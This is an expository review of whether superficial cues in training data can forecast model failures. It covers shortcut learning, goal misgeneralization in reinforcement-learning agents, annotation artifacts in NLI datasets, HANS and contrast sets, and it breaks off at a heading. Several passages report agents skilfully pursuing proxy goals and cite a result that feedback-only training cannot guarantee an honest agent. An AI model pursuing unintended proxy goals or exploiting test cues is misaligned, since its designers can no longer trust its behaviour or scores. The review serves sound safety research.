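# Can the superficial cues a model relies on predict where its learned goals will fail?

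## What a cue is, what a learned goal is, and what counts as a forecast

A machine-learning model gets its behaviour from examples instead of hand-written rules. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the answers the designers supplied or, for a system that acts, until its actions earn a high reward. But if nearly every photograph of a cow in the training set also shows grass, a model that detects grass will do about as well as one that detects cows, and the designers may not find out which one they have until someone tests it on a photograph of a cow on a beach.

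Researchers call this shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) collects cases from image recognition, language processing, game playing and hiring software. One model detected pneumonia well in X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly in X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance by a metal token on the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's rate of pneumonia.

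People usually discover failures like these only after they happen. But the grass and the metal token were in the data all along, which suggests that someone could look for them beforehand and predict where the model will go wrong. For systems that act, a more ambitious goal is to predict what the system will pursue instead of what its designers intended. Whether either kind of prediction works is an empirical question, and testing it requires precisely defined terms.

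### Cues and target features

The standard illustration is a classifier that separates wolves from huskies. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately built a bad one to see whether people would notice. They trained a simple model on 20 photographs, which they picked by hand so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the model predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. They showed ten of these predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Ten students trusted the model, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible basis for its predictions. After the students saw which parts of each image the model had used, 25 mentioned snow and only three still trusted the model.

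Snow is the *cue* here, a feature of the input that correlates with the right answer in training but is not what the task is about. The animal's appearance is the *target feature*, which the designers want the model to use. *Reliance* is how much a model's output changes when only the cue changes. One could measure it by painting out the snow behind a wolf and checking whether the answer changes.

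Photographs from the same source as the training set are *in-distribution*. Photographs from a different source are *off-distribution*, and the change of source is a *distribution shift*. Many shifts would not particularly harm a snow detector. For example, its accuracy might stay the same on new photographs of wolves in snow taken with a different camera. Exposing its reliance on snow takes a *distinguishing case*, an input on which following the cue and following the target feature lead to different outputs, such as a husky in snow or a wolf on grass.

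### Two classifiers with the same perfect score

Suppose a training set consists of 500 photographs of wolves in snow and 500 of huskies on grass. Classifier A responds to the animal and classifier B to the snow. Both label all 1,000 photographs correctly. They also score 100% on a held-out test of new photographs from the same source, because snow and wolves coincide there too.

A new test set has 1,000 photographs, and cue and target conflict in 400 of them. Classifier A gets all 1,000 right. Classifier B gets only the 600 without a conflict right, so it scores 60%. A model whose only errors come from following the cue scores 1 − *rd*, where *d* is the share of test cases in which cue and target conflict and *r* is the share of those cases on which the model follows the cue. In training *d* is zero, so the score doesn't depend on *r*.

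Accuracy, error rates by class and similar measures can't distinguish A from B in distribution, because they depend only on the model's answers and the correct answers, and A and B give the same answer to every in-distribution photograph. More photographs from the same source would not help, because A and B would agree on those too. A few exceptions in the training data don't change much either, since B still scores 99% with ten conflicts per thousand photographs.

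The argument applies only to scores on answers. A and B may still differ in how they respond to edited photographs, in their internal workings, or in what their design made easy to learn, and a forecast has to be based on evidence of such differences.

Real models that perform similarly on familiar data can perform very differently on unfamiliar data. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of the language model BERT on the same set of sentence pairs. The copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on familiar data, but between 0.0% and 66.2% on pairs in which the subject and object had swapped places.

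D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many models with equally good held-out scores. Which model it returns may depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed. They contrast this with a structural conflict, in which the cue carries information that the rest of the input lacks, so the best in-distribution model has to use it. Doctors' ink marks around suspicious skin lesions are an example, since the judgement behind the marks may draw on things the photograph does not show. Under a structural conflict, every well-trained model should share the defect, so knowing the dataset helps a great deal in predicting failures, whereas under underspecification someone has to examine the particular model.

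### Wrong goals and plain incompetence

Unlike a classifier, which gives one answer, an agent takes a series of actions. It usually learns by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward. In unfamiliar surroundings, an agent may fail to act competently, which is a *capability failure*, or it may skilfully pursue the wrong goal, which is *goal misgeneralization*. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In the best-known example, a video-game agent was trained on levels where a coin was always at the end. When the coin was placed elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

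*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes both kinds of failure in a single agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a correct order that it did not know at the start. In training, it was accompanied by an expert bot that visited them in the correct order, and it learned to follow the bot. When the researchers flipped the agent's view vertically, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent avoided every obstacle and followed that bot, collecting repeated penalties even though its observations included them. Because it followed so competently, it scored worse than if it had done nothing or moved at random, which would usually have earned zero or one point.

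The two groups distinguish these failures differently. Langosco and colleagues test whether the agent's path is better explained by optimising some reward or by running a fixed routine with no objective. They count the case as goal misgeneralization if the agent receives low reward and the goal-directed explanation fits better. On a grid small enough to calculate this, they found a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old location was goal-directed, and 0.07 for the path of an agent that got stuck. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

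Shah and colleagues use a looser test that applies to any learning system. A model is *capable* of a task if a little tuning would make it do the task well, and its behaviour is *consistent with a goal* if it already does that task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the model has the capabilities for the intended goal in a new setting, but its behaviour there is consistent with some other goal. This definition doesn't require the model to represent the goal internally or to desire it. Later definitions keep the same core idea. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) describes an agent that performs competently but pursues unintended goals on off-distribution inputs.

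The *proxy goal* is the unintended goal that coincided with the intended one during training. A model can learn it instead of the intended goal even if the feedback was correct throughout, which is why the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes goal misgeneralization from goal misspecification, where the stated goal was itself a poor stand-in for what people wanted. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved that no training strategy that relies on feedback and depends only on the agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even with perfect feedback, because an agent that gives the answers its evaluators would judge true can do equally well.

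The snow detector with 99% has a counterpart among learned goals. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) let α be the share of training situations that distinguish the proxy goal from the true goal, and β the share after deployment. In each such situation, some way of pursuing the proxy goal loses more than *C* of the true reward, which is on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose training stops anywhere within ε of the best possible average reward. If α is no larger than ε, training may end with a policy that pursues the proxy goal perfectly and loses more than β × *C* after deployment. How often this happens depends on which policies the learning algorithm favours.

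### Snow detection as a goal

Shah and colleagues also apply their interpretation to image classifiers. In an appendix, they list "detect wolves" as the wolf classifier's intended goal, "detect snow" as its misgeneralized goal, and image feature detection as the capability it retains. They do the same for the pneumonia model and for a skin-cancer model that responded to rulers in the photographs.

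This reading makes a more specific claim than "the model is brittle". A snow detector should still detect snow accurately in new photographs, so its errors should fall on huskies in snow and wolves on grass, which anyone can check. The reading also makes evidence from classifiers, which are easy to train by the hundred, relevant to agents. Geirhos and colleagues describe much the same pattern without referring to goals, as a failure to generalise "in the intended direction" rather than a failure to generalise at all.

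Saying that a classifier has a "goal" stretches the word, because a classifier does not plan. An agent shows its competence by getting round obstacles and trying a second route when the first one fails. A classifier has no chance to do either, so almost any consistent error can pass for the skilled pursuit of some goal. For example, a broken classifier that answers "wolf" to every input could be described as competently pursuing the goal of answering "wolf". Shah and colleagues try to rule out such cases by requiring a non-trivial task, but this leaves open what counts as trivial. Langosco and colleagues consider failures of capability and failures of goal hard to separate in supervised learning (training on labelled answers). They prefer reinforcement learning, where capability corresponds roughly to understanding how the environment works, and the goal to the reward function.

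Geirhos and colleagues adapt Morgan's Canon, a rule from animal psychology, into the rule that researchers should not credit a model with a high-level ability if a shortcut explains the result. By the same reasoning, we can say that the wolf classifier detects snow, but not that it seeks snow. Classifiers can provide good evidence about whether a cue predicts errors, but evidence about whether anyone can predict a goal has to come mainly from systems that act.

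### Four questions

The claim that a cue predicted a failure breaks down into four questions, each of which needs its own evidence:

1. Does the cue predict the answer in the data?
2. Does this particular model rely on it?
3. Does behaviour fail where cue and target part?
4. Does the model then stay competent in pursuit of a proxy goal that could have been named beforehand?

A cue may predict the answer perfectly and still play no part in a given model's decisions. Geirhos and colleagues made a toy set of images in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. Location, shape and the number of white pixels each predicted the answer, the last because the moons were smaller. A plain, fully connected network learned location and did no better than guessing once the objects moved. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters across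 an image, could not have taken that shortcut. Similarly, in some sentence-pair datasets one sentence of each pair gives away the answer, but a model trained on them may or may not use that cue.

Relying on a cue does no harm if the model never encounters cases where the cue and the correct answer conflict. A drop in accuracy is also not enough to show what the model is doing. On the 400 conflicting photographs, a model that follows the snow gets none right, while a model that guesses gets about 200. An overall score of 80% could therefore mean that the model guesses on the conflicting photographs, or that it follows the snow on half of them and gets the other half right. Telling which requires examining individual errors or editing the snow to see how the model's answers change.

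The word "beforehand" matters most in the fourth question because, after a failure, an observer can nearly always find some goal that the behaviour served. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their framework "does not predict in advance" whether training will yield the intended goal or another one. They think a better understanding of inductive biases, the built-in tendencies of a model and its training algorithm, might allow such predictions.

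### What makes a forecast worth having

A *forecast* is a prediction of off-distribution behaviour made without looking at the model's off-distribution outputs. Forecasts can draw on different kinds of evidence. Brown and Young try to predict an agent's preferences among new objects from its training history alone. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, use the model's internals, but only as they appear on familiar inputs. They treat testable predictions about unseen conditions as one standard for whether anyone understands the model. They also take an instrumentalist view, on which a concept is justified by the predictions it supports, whether or not it names a real mechanism inside the model. It is probably safest to treat "goal" the same way.

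A forecast also has to be a claim that could turn out wrong. "This model will label at least nine in ten huskies in snow as wolves" would be wrong if the model mislabeled only half of them, but "this model may be unreliable in new settings" is compatible with any outcome. The wolf classifier is weak evidence that cues can forecast failures, because its makers planted the cue and knew what to expect.

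Finally, a forecast should beat a simple alternative. For agents, Brown and Young name two naive expectations: that the agent will act erratically off-distribution, or that it will pursue the last goal it was trained on. For classifiers, the obvious alternative is in-distribution accuracy, which is a much stronger baseline than the example of A and B suggests. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data across thousands of models. For 1,060 image classifiers and a re-collected version of their test set, a straight line through the suitably rescaled accuracies had an R² of 0.995, so accuracy on the original set accounted for nearly all the variation in accuracy on the new one. For satellite images from later years, the R² was 0.984. On shifts like these, an analysis of cues can add very little to a forecast of which model will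 do better.

Accuracy on familiar data sometimes fails to predict accuracy on new data, and a cue is often involved. Among models that detect tumours in tissue slides, Miller and colleagues found that those with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% to 95% on a new one, partly because hospitals stain and scan their slides differently. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports that the usual link broke down for handwritten digits whose colour correlated with the label, provided that the training data also contained wrong labels and the models had fitted them completely. The model that is more accurate on familiar data can also be less accurate on new data. Ribeiro and colleagues compared two classifiers that sort texts into Christian and atheist, one trained on raw newsgroup posts and the other on posts with many giveaway features, such as author names, removed. The classifier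 trained on raw posts was more accurate on familiar data (94.0% versus 88.6%) but less accurate on new web pages (57.3% versus 69.0%).

More elaborate baselines have the same problem. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, tested ten methods for predicting off-distribution performance on 29 datasets with 1,444 trained models. These methods have an easier task than a forecaster does, because they use the model's responses to the new inputs and lack only the correct answers. On one standard set of artificially corrupted images, nine of the ten methods ranked the models well, with a rank correlation above 0.7. On the three datasets where a known cue conflicts with the label, one method reached that level for birds on the wrong background, none for blond men, and one for ill female patients. Several rankings were nearly reversed. The failure disappeared when Yu and colleagues ran five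 of the methods on subgroups without a strong cue. They suspect the methods fail because the models are overconfident. A model that has learned to associate blond hair with women, for example, would confidently classify blond men as not blond.

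## Sentence-pair classifiers that answer from half the question

Natural language inference is a test in which a model reads two sentences, a *premise* and a *hypothesis*, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open (the "neutral" label). For example, the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors", contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch" and leaves open "Some puppies are running to catch a stick".

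Crowd workers for the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) received these sentences as a guide. They then read captions of photographs and wrote one new hypothesis per label for each caption, which produced more than half a million sentence pairs. A later dataset, MultiNLI (MNLI), was built the same way with premises from fiction, letters, telephone calls and other sources.

People who have to contradict hundreds of captions soon settle on formulas, and Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) used word counts to identify several in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. To write a contradiction, workers often added "nobody" or "no", or said the people in the photograph were asleep. For a neutral sentence, they added a purpose, a cause or an adjective such as "tall". For an entailment, they replaced "guitar" with "instrument" or "dog" with "animal", perhaps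 because the guide had done the same. Sentence length was also related to the label. About half of the hypotheses with 12 or more words were neutral, and a similar share of those with five or fewer were entailments. Cues like these, which come from the way people wrote or labelled the examples, are called *annotation artifacts*.

### What the hypothesis gives away

To measure the artifacts, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, using single words and pairs of adjacent words. The correct label depends on both sentences, so a classifier without the premise should do little better than always choosing the most common label. That strategy scores 34.3% on SNLI, but the classifier scored 67.0%. On MNLI, the figures were 35.4% and 53.9%. A model trained on only part of each input, to test how well that part predicts the answer, is called a *partial-input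 baseline*.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a similar test with a neural network on ten datasets. The network was more accurate than always guessing the most common label on six of them, but not on the other four. The gap was largest on SNLI, where the network scored 69.0% and guessing the most common label scored 34.3%. In SNLI, "Nobody" appeared 52 times, always in examples labeled as contradictions, and 88% of the uses of "sleeping" were also in contradictions.

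Some gains came from something other than giveaway words. In one dataset, a program had swapped a word in each sentence for a supposed paraphrase. Bad swaps often made the sentence ungrammatical, and the network seems to have picked up on the grammar. In another dataset, it correctly judged that experts are sentient and that a campaign is not. Using such knowledge about the world is less clearly a flaw than relying on a giveaway word, but a partial-input score counts both the same way.

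These baselines show whether the cue predicts the answer in the data, which is the first of the four questions. Gururangan and colleagues also tested whether full models, which receive both sentences, use the cues. They divided each test set into "easy" items, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" items, which it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI items and 72.7% on the hard ones. The researchers concluded that such models "rely heavily" on artifacts.

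The numbers support a weaker conclusion, that on most hard items the full model did something the hypothesis-only classifier could not. That classifier gets every hard item wrong, so the full model can have agreed with it only on the 27.3% of hard items where the full model was also wrong. Some of those mistakes probably had other causes, since a hard item may simply be difficult.

### Naming the mistake before the test

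A model that uses both sentences could still be relying on a shortcut. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) looked for cues in how the two sentences relate to each other. They named three rules of thumb that a model might learn from MNLI and counted the training pairs that supported and contradicted each one.

| Rule: the premise entails... | A pair on which the rule fails | Pairs for | Pairs against |
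|---|---|---|---|
| any sentence made up of its words (lexical overlap) | The doctor was paid by the actor. / The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 | 261 |
| any unbroken run of its words (subsequence) | The doctor near the actor danced. / The actor danced. | 1,274 | 72 |
| any complete grammatical unit within it (constituent) | If the artist slept, the actor ran. / The artist slept. | 1,004 | 58 |

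Each rule is a special case of the one above it, so the counts overlap. A model may not learn much even from the 261 counterexamples to the first rule. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as when the premise is "I don't care" and the hypothesis is "I care", and a model could handle those with a separate rule about negation.

From this they predicted that models trained on MNLI would answer "entailment" whenever one of the rules gave that answer, even when it was wrong. To test this, they built a challenge set, HANS, from 30 sentence templates with 1,000 pairs each. The rule gives the right answer in half of the templates and the wrong one in the other half, so the second half consists entirely of distinguishing cases. They also chose nouns and verbs that were plausible in either order, such as a doctor visiting a lawyer or a lawyer visiting a doctor,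 so that a model couldn't find the answer by judging which event is more likely.

Four models of different designs, including BERT, were nearly always right where the rules were right, but where the rules were wrong their accuracy was below 10% in most cases. BERT had scored 84% on MNLI, but it got every pair wrong when the subject and object had swapped places.

Neither guessing nor overly hard sentences explain the models' results. Guessing would have scored 50%, since HANS accepts only two answers, entailment or not. Crowd workers averaged 76% on a sample (75% where the answer was entailment, 77% where it was not), and three linguists averaged 97%.

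The forecast also did better than the obvious alternative of going by accuracy on familiar data, which would have predicted decent scores throughout, with BERT's the highest. The best model on the subsequence items was SPINN, which works from a parse tree and had the lowest MNLI score of the four (67.0%).

The rules predicted the kind of mistake very well, but more detailed predictions did worse. McCoy and colleagues had reasons to expect that a model that ignores word order would adopt the lexical overlap rule, one that reads from left to right would adopt the subsequence rule, and one that uses parse trees would adopt the constituent rule. Instead, every model failed on all three kinds of item. The rules also predicted the frequency of mistakes rather poorly. BERT did worse on the subsequence items than on the constituent items, even though the constituent rule is narrower. Its results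 also varied among the constituent items. It recognised 49% of the time that sentences like "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced" do not entail the first clause (the doctor resigned), but it never recognised that they do not entail the second (the lawyer danced).

I would make two deductions from the forecast's score.

The test was not entirely blind, because two of the three researchers had already tried one of the constructions in a pilot study. The hypothesis in every HANS pair reuses the premise's words, so the scores alone can't rule out that some other feature of these short, artificial sentences prompts the answer "entailment".

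A retraining experiment suggests that the training data is the most likely cause of the failures on HANS. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to MNLI, about 8% of its size, most of the models did very well on HANS, and BERT's MNLI score rose slightly. But the added pairs could also introduce a new cue. In one run, they left out the passive sentences whose correct answer was entailment and kept those whose answer was not. BERT then scored 0% on the passive sentences they had left out, probably because it had learned that a passive premise never entails the hypothesis.

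### The same forecast for a hundred models

A forecast made from the dataset is the same for every model trained on it. For *BERTs of a feather*, McCoy and colleagues trained their 100 copies of BERT on MNLI, varying only the order of the examples and the initial weights of the final layer. On familiar data, the copies scored almost the same, and any two of them gave the same label to 93.1% of the items on average.

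On HANS items that break the lexical overlap rule, the copies' accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%, with a mean of 28%. Results varied less for the other two rules, with no copy exceeding 14% where the subsequence rule fails or 24% where the constituent rule fails. Accuracy also depended on the type of sentence. No copy got more than 4% right on passives such as "The senators were helped by the managers", but accuracy ranged from 4% to 76% on sentences with an extra prepositional phrase, such as "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors".

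Knowing the dataset was enough to predict that all 100 models would fail on passives. For prepositional phrases, it was enough to predict the models' average result but was very little help in predicting any one model's. The goals that agents learn can similarly depend on the random seed.

The copies may differ in ways detectable from their weights. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a finding by Juneja and colleagues that the copies fall into two groups, one that uses syntax with some success and one that treats a sentence roughly as a bag of words. The groups occupy separate basins of the loss landscape, meaning that a path from the weights of a model in one group to those of a model in the other passes through weights that perform worse. Someone might be able to use this to sort new copies before running them on HANS,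 but they would first need to know how at least one member of each group behaves.

### A sufficient cue and a used one

Partial-input baselines have drawn two opposing objections. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, showed that a baseline can miss an artifact. They added one code word to each premise and one to each hypothesis, so that only the combination revealed the label. For instance, when the premise contained A, B in the hypothesis meant entailment, F meant contradiction and D meant neutral. A partial-input baseline can't exploit these code words, but a model that sees both sentences can score 100% without understanding either sentence.

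Feng and colleagues then looked for something similar in SNLI. A BERT classifier that received only the hypothesis scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the premise raised the score to 74.6% and solved 15% of the items that had counted as hard. Given "camera" and "The young boy is crying", the classifier correctly answered "contradiction", apparently because children in captions that mention a camera tend to be smiling. They consider the noun an artifact because it looks useless to a human reader. That seems right for "camera", but in another of their examples the noun is "train" and the hypothesis is about a boy playing with toys, so part of the gain may come from ordinary inference.

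HANS illustrates their point better. It tests for reliance on word overlap between the premise and the hypothesis, which a classifier given only the hypothesis cannot detect.

The opposite objection is that a model may ignore an artifact that is there. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare the model to a student whose practice questions can be solved by cheating. A student who sees only half of each question has to cheat, but one who sees the whole question may still learn to solve it properly.

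They selected SNLI items that simple models had answered correctly, mostly ones that the hypothesis seemed to give away, and rewrote the premise so that the correct answer changed. One premise had a little girl walking an ox in a lush green field, which contradicts the hypothesis that she is riding it in a desert. In the new version the ox carries her through the Sahara. A model that looks only at the hypothesis must give the same answer both times. (Contrast sets, collections of small edits that mostly change the correct answer, apply the same idea more widely.)

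RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, received both sentences and had ordinary SNLI training. It got between 76% and 90% of the edited items right for five of the six possible label changes, but only 42% for the change from neutral to entailment. A simpler model that also received both sentences, but used only words and short phrases, got 16% right across all six. RoBERTa was clearly using the premise, though the 42% suggests that it sometimes relied on the cue instead.

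These results are compatible with HANS because the overlap rule also requires both sentences, so a model can respond to the premise and still use it badly. Srikanth and Rudinger show that even when the hypothesis is enough to get the answer, we can't infer that the model uses only the hypothesis.

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested whether classifiers use the superficial cues present in their training data. They took ten surface patterns that predict labels in MNLI and had a language model edit each one out of sentence pairs while preserving the relation between the sentences. They counted a pattern as used if removing it reliably lowered a classifier's confidence in the associated label. BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six, even though both had trained on the same data. The patterns RoBERTa did not use included those associated with contradiction. For sentiment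 classifiers, the same procedure found cues in the data but none that the model used.

A study of court rulings shows how large the gap between sufficiency and use can be. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, trained models to predict whether claims at the UK Employment Tribunal would succeed. The models used summaries of rulings, which judges write after deciding the case, so the outcome can leak into the wording. A language model checked the 5,000 three-word phrases the main classifier used and marked 200 as leaks, such as "claimant failed to".

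The measure was macro-F1, which scores how completely and accurately a model identifies each possible outcome, then averages those scores. The classifier scored 62.27 with all 5,000 phrases. A classifier trained on only the 200 leaked phrases scored 56.07, whereas always predicting a loss would score about 22 given the dataset's mix of outcomes. Although the leaked phrases were this predictive on their own, the full classifier's score fell only to 60.85 when Watson and colleagues masked them in the test set. A classifier they retrained without the leaks scored 61.62.

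Watson and colleagues interpret the fall of 1.42 points as evidence that the model relies on the leaks. The fall is evidence of some reliance, but it is small on average, and with 1,128 test claims part of it could be chance. The effect may be larger on claims that contain leaks, since human annotators found leakage in only about a quarter of the claims. It is also unclear how many of the 200 phrases are really leaks, because the language model agreed with a law professor on just 53% of a sample of 30. One of the phrases, "unauthorised deduction from", could simply describe what the claim is about.

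Masking a cue is also a less demanding test than reversing it. Without the leaked phrases, a classifier can still use the rest of the text, which mostly supports the same answer. To find out what it does when the phrases and the rest of the text conflict, researchers would have to test it on rulings that say "claimant failed to" about a claimant who won.

### Newer datasets and newer models

Replacing crowd workers with language models has not removed the artifacts. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral the original SNLI instructions. Hypothesis-only classifiers based on BERT scored between 86% and 96% on the generated sentences, compared with 72% on the human-written equivalent. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 of its roughly 45,000 contradictions.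 GPT-4's artifacts also resembled the human ones, as a hypothesis-only classifier trained on the human sentences did better on GPT-4's sentences (88%) than on new human ones.

Multiple-choice tests have a similar weakness. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four language models the answer options without the question. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, the models beat the strategy of always choosing the most common answer letter, by up to 33 percentage points. Memorisation did not seem to explain these scores, because the models did no better than that strategy when they received the question but no informative options. Sometimes a model could work out the question from the options.

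In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) repeated the experiment with 12 newer models and read samples of their written reasoning. GPT-5 got 55.7% of a set of school science questions right from the answer options alone. Some of the reasoning was shallow, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number, but more often the models recalled facts, eliminated false statements or reconstructed the question. When they tried to reconstruct a science question, their version matched the original 83% of the time if they chose the right answer and 9% of the time if they chose a wrong one. Written reasoning doesn't reliably show how a model reached its answer, but these figures suggest that not every success on partial input comes from superficial cues.

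Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight large language models, including Grok 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on natural language inference. They deleted every noun from the sentences and measured how much of each model's lead over chance remained. To rule out memorisation, they used new sentence pairs with premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Some hypotheses followed MNLI's instructions and examples, and others avoided the best-known cues.

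When nouns were removed from the text, the models kept 50% to 75% of their lead on the MNLI-style pairs and 37% to 57% on the cue-free pairs. When only nouns and verbs remained, which removed words such as "not" and "never", all seven models tested this way kept more of their lead on the cue-free pairs. Current models can evidently still use the old cues when they have little other information.

When the sentences are intact, the models hardly seem to need the cues. All eight scored between 93% and 98% on the cue-free pairs, so a forecast that they would fail there, based on their scores without nouns, would have been wrong for all eight. Results on the easy and hard items of MNLI show a similar pattern. In 2018 the best full model that Gururangan and colleagues tested scored 87.6% on the easy items and 64.1% on the hard ones. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis report 93.6% and 87.4% for OLMo 3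 32B, an open model, on a split they made with a slightly different hypothesis-only classifier.

That comparison covers cues in the hypothesis, not the word overlap that HANS tests. The study's closest test to HANS is ANLI, a dataset whose writers tried to fool strong models. Scores on its intact sentences ranged from 51% for the smallest OLMo model to 78% for Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers. ANLI is still difficult for these models, but its writers did not specify a rule in advance, so one cannot tell from a wrong answer which cue, if any, the model followed.

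## Contrast sets and counterfactual edits as tests of what a model uses

Editing one part of a test item and leaving the rest alone makes it easier to tell what a model's answer depends on. Srikanth and Rudinger applied this idea by rewriting premises. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) had already proposed it as a routine step for every new language dataset.

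### Making and scoring a contrast set

An expert makes small edits to a test example, called the *pivot*, and most of these edits change the correct answer. The pivot and its edited versions form a *contrast set*. Small edits usually leave the pivot's cues in place, so a model that relies on a cue will tend to give the same answer even when the correct one has changed. Gardner and colleagues recommend that the dataset's creators write the edits themselves without looking at a model's outputs, because doing so would bias the edits towards that model's quirks.

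The *local decision boundary* around a pivot *x* is the set of all inputs within some distance ε of *x*, together with their correct labels. A contrast set is a sample from that set. There is no obvious way to measure distance between texts, so in practice the expert judges which edits are small.

One of their sets comes from NLVR2, a dataset in which a model sees two photographs and decides whether a sentence about them is true. In the pivot, the sentence truly describes two chow dogs of similar colour and pose, face to face in one image. Three edits to the sentence make it false. (A fourth edit replaces a photograph instead.) Here is how two imaginary models would do on the pivot and the edited sentences:

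| Sentence | Correct answer | Model that ignores colour | Model that always answers "false" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two similarly coloured dogs (pivot) | true | true | false |
| Two similarly coloured cats | false | false | false |
| Three similarly coloured dogs | false | false | false |
| Two differently coloured dogs | false | true | false |

Both models get three of the four right, and the second gets every edited sentence right without using the input. *Contrast consistency* is a stricter measure, the share of sets in which a model gets every item right, including the pivot, so both models fail this set.

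The first model's mistake shows that it ignores colour, but doesn't show what it uses instead. Measuring reliance on a cue directly would mean changing the cue while keeping the correct answer the same. Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021) call this an invariance test in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*. They call an edit that should change the answer a sensitivity test, and contrast sets are mostly tests of this second kind.

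### How much inconsistency to expect

Consistency falls as sets get larger, even if a model has no systematic weakness. A model that is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, gets every item right in only 66% of sets of four (0.9⁴) and 59% of sets of five. A low consistency score therefore has to be compared with the score that independent errors would produce.

Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a model at or near the state of the art on each. The scores below are percentages, but the datasets use different measures, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

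| Dataset | Task | Original test | Edited examples | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLVR2 | Is a sentence true of two photographs? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| IMDb | Is a film review positive? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| MATRES | Which of two events came first? | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| UD English | What does a prepositional phrase modify? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| PERSPECTRUM | Does an argument support a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
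| DROP | Counting and arithmetic about a paragraph | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Quoref | Working out who or what a text refers to | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES | Applying a described cause to a new situation | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a paragraph | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

The film reviews have one edit per pivot, so the baseline for consistency is the product of the two accuracies, 79.0%. The model's consistency was 77.8%, which adds almost no information beyond the two accuracies.

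The parser, a program that works out grammatical structure, had a consistency of only 17.3%, below its baseline of 29.8%. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "talks". If the phrase becomes "with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". The parser's scores imply that it got exactly one sentence right in about 76% of pairs. We would expect this if it chose the likelier attachment based on "demanded", "talks" and "with", and mostly disregarded the rest of the phrase. Gardner and colleagues reach the same diagnosis. Ordinary testing had given little warning of the problem, since the parser scores 95.7% on a standard benchmark.

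Some of the drops may occur only because the edited examples are harder. On four of the datasets, the researchers answered both originals and edits themselves, though nobody answered edits they had written. Their scores were 0.4 points (IMDb) to 6.8 points (Quoref) lower on the edits, while the models' scores on the same datasets were 4.6 to 15.2 points lower. Difficulty could explain a good part of the models' drop on Quoref but very little of their drop on IMDb.

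The model's score also depends on the kind of edit. DROP questions about the order of events usually mention the events in the same order as the paragraph. The model scored 67.5 on edits that added a reasoning step but only 47.3 on edits that reordered events. Reordering adds little difficulty for a reader, so the model had probably relied on the usual order. However, this breakdown covers only 100 edited examples.

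### Training on the edits

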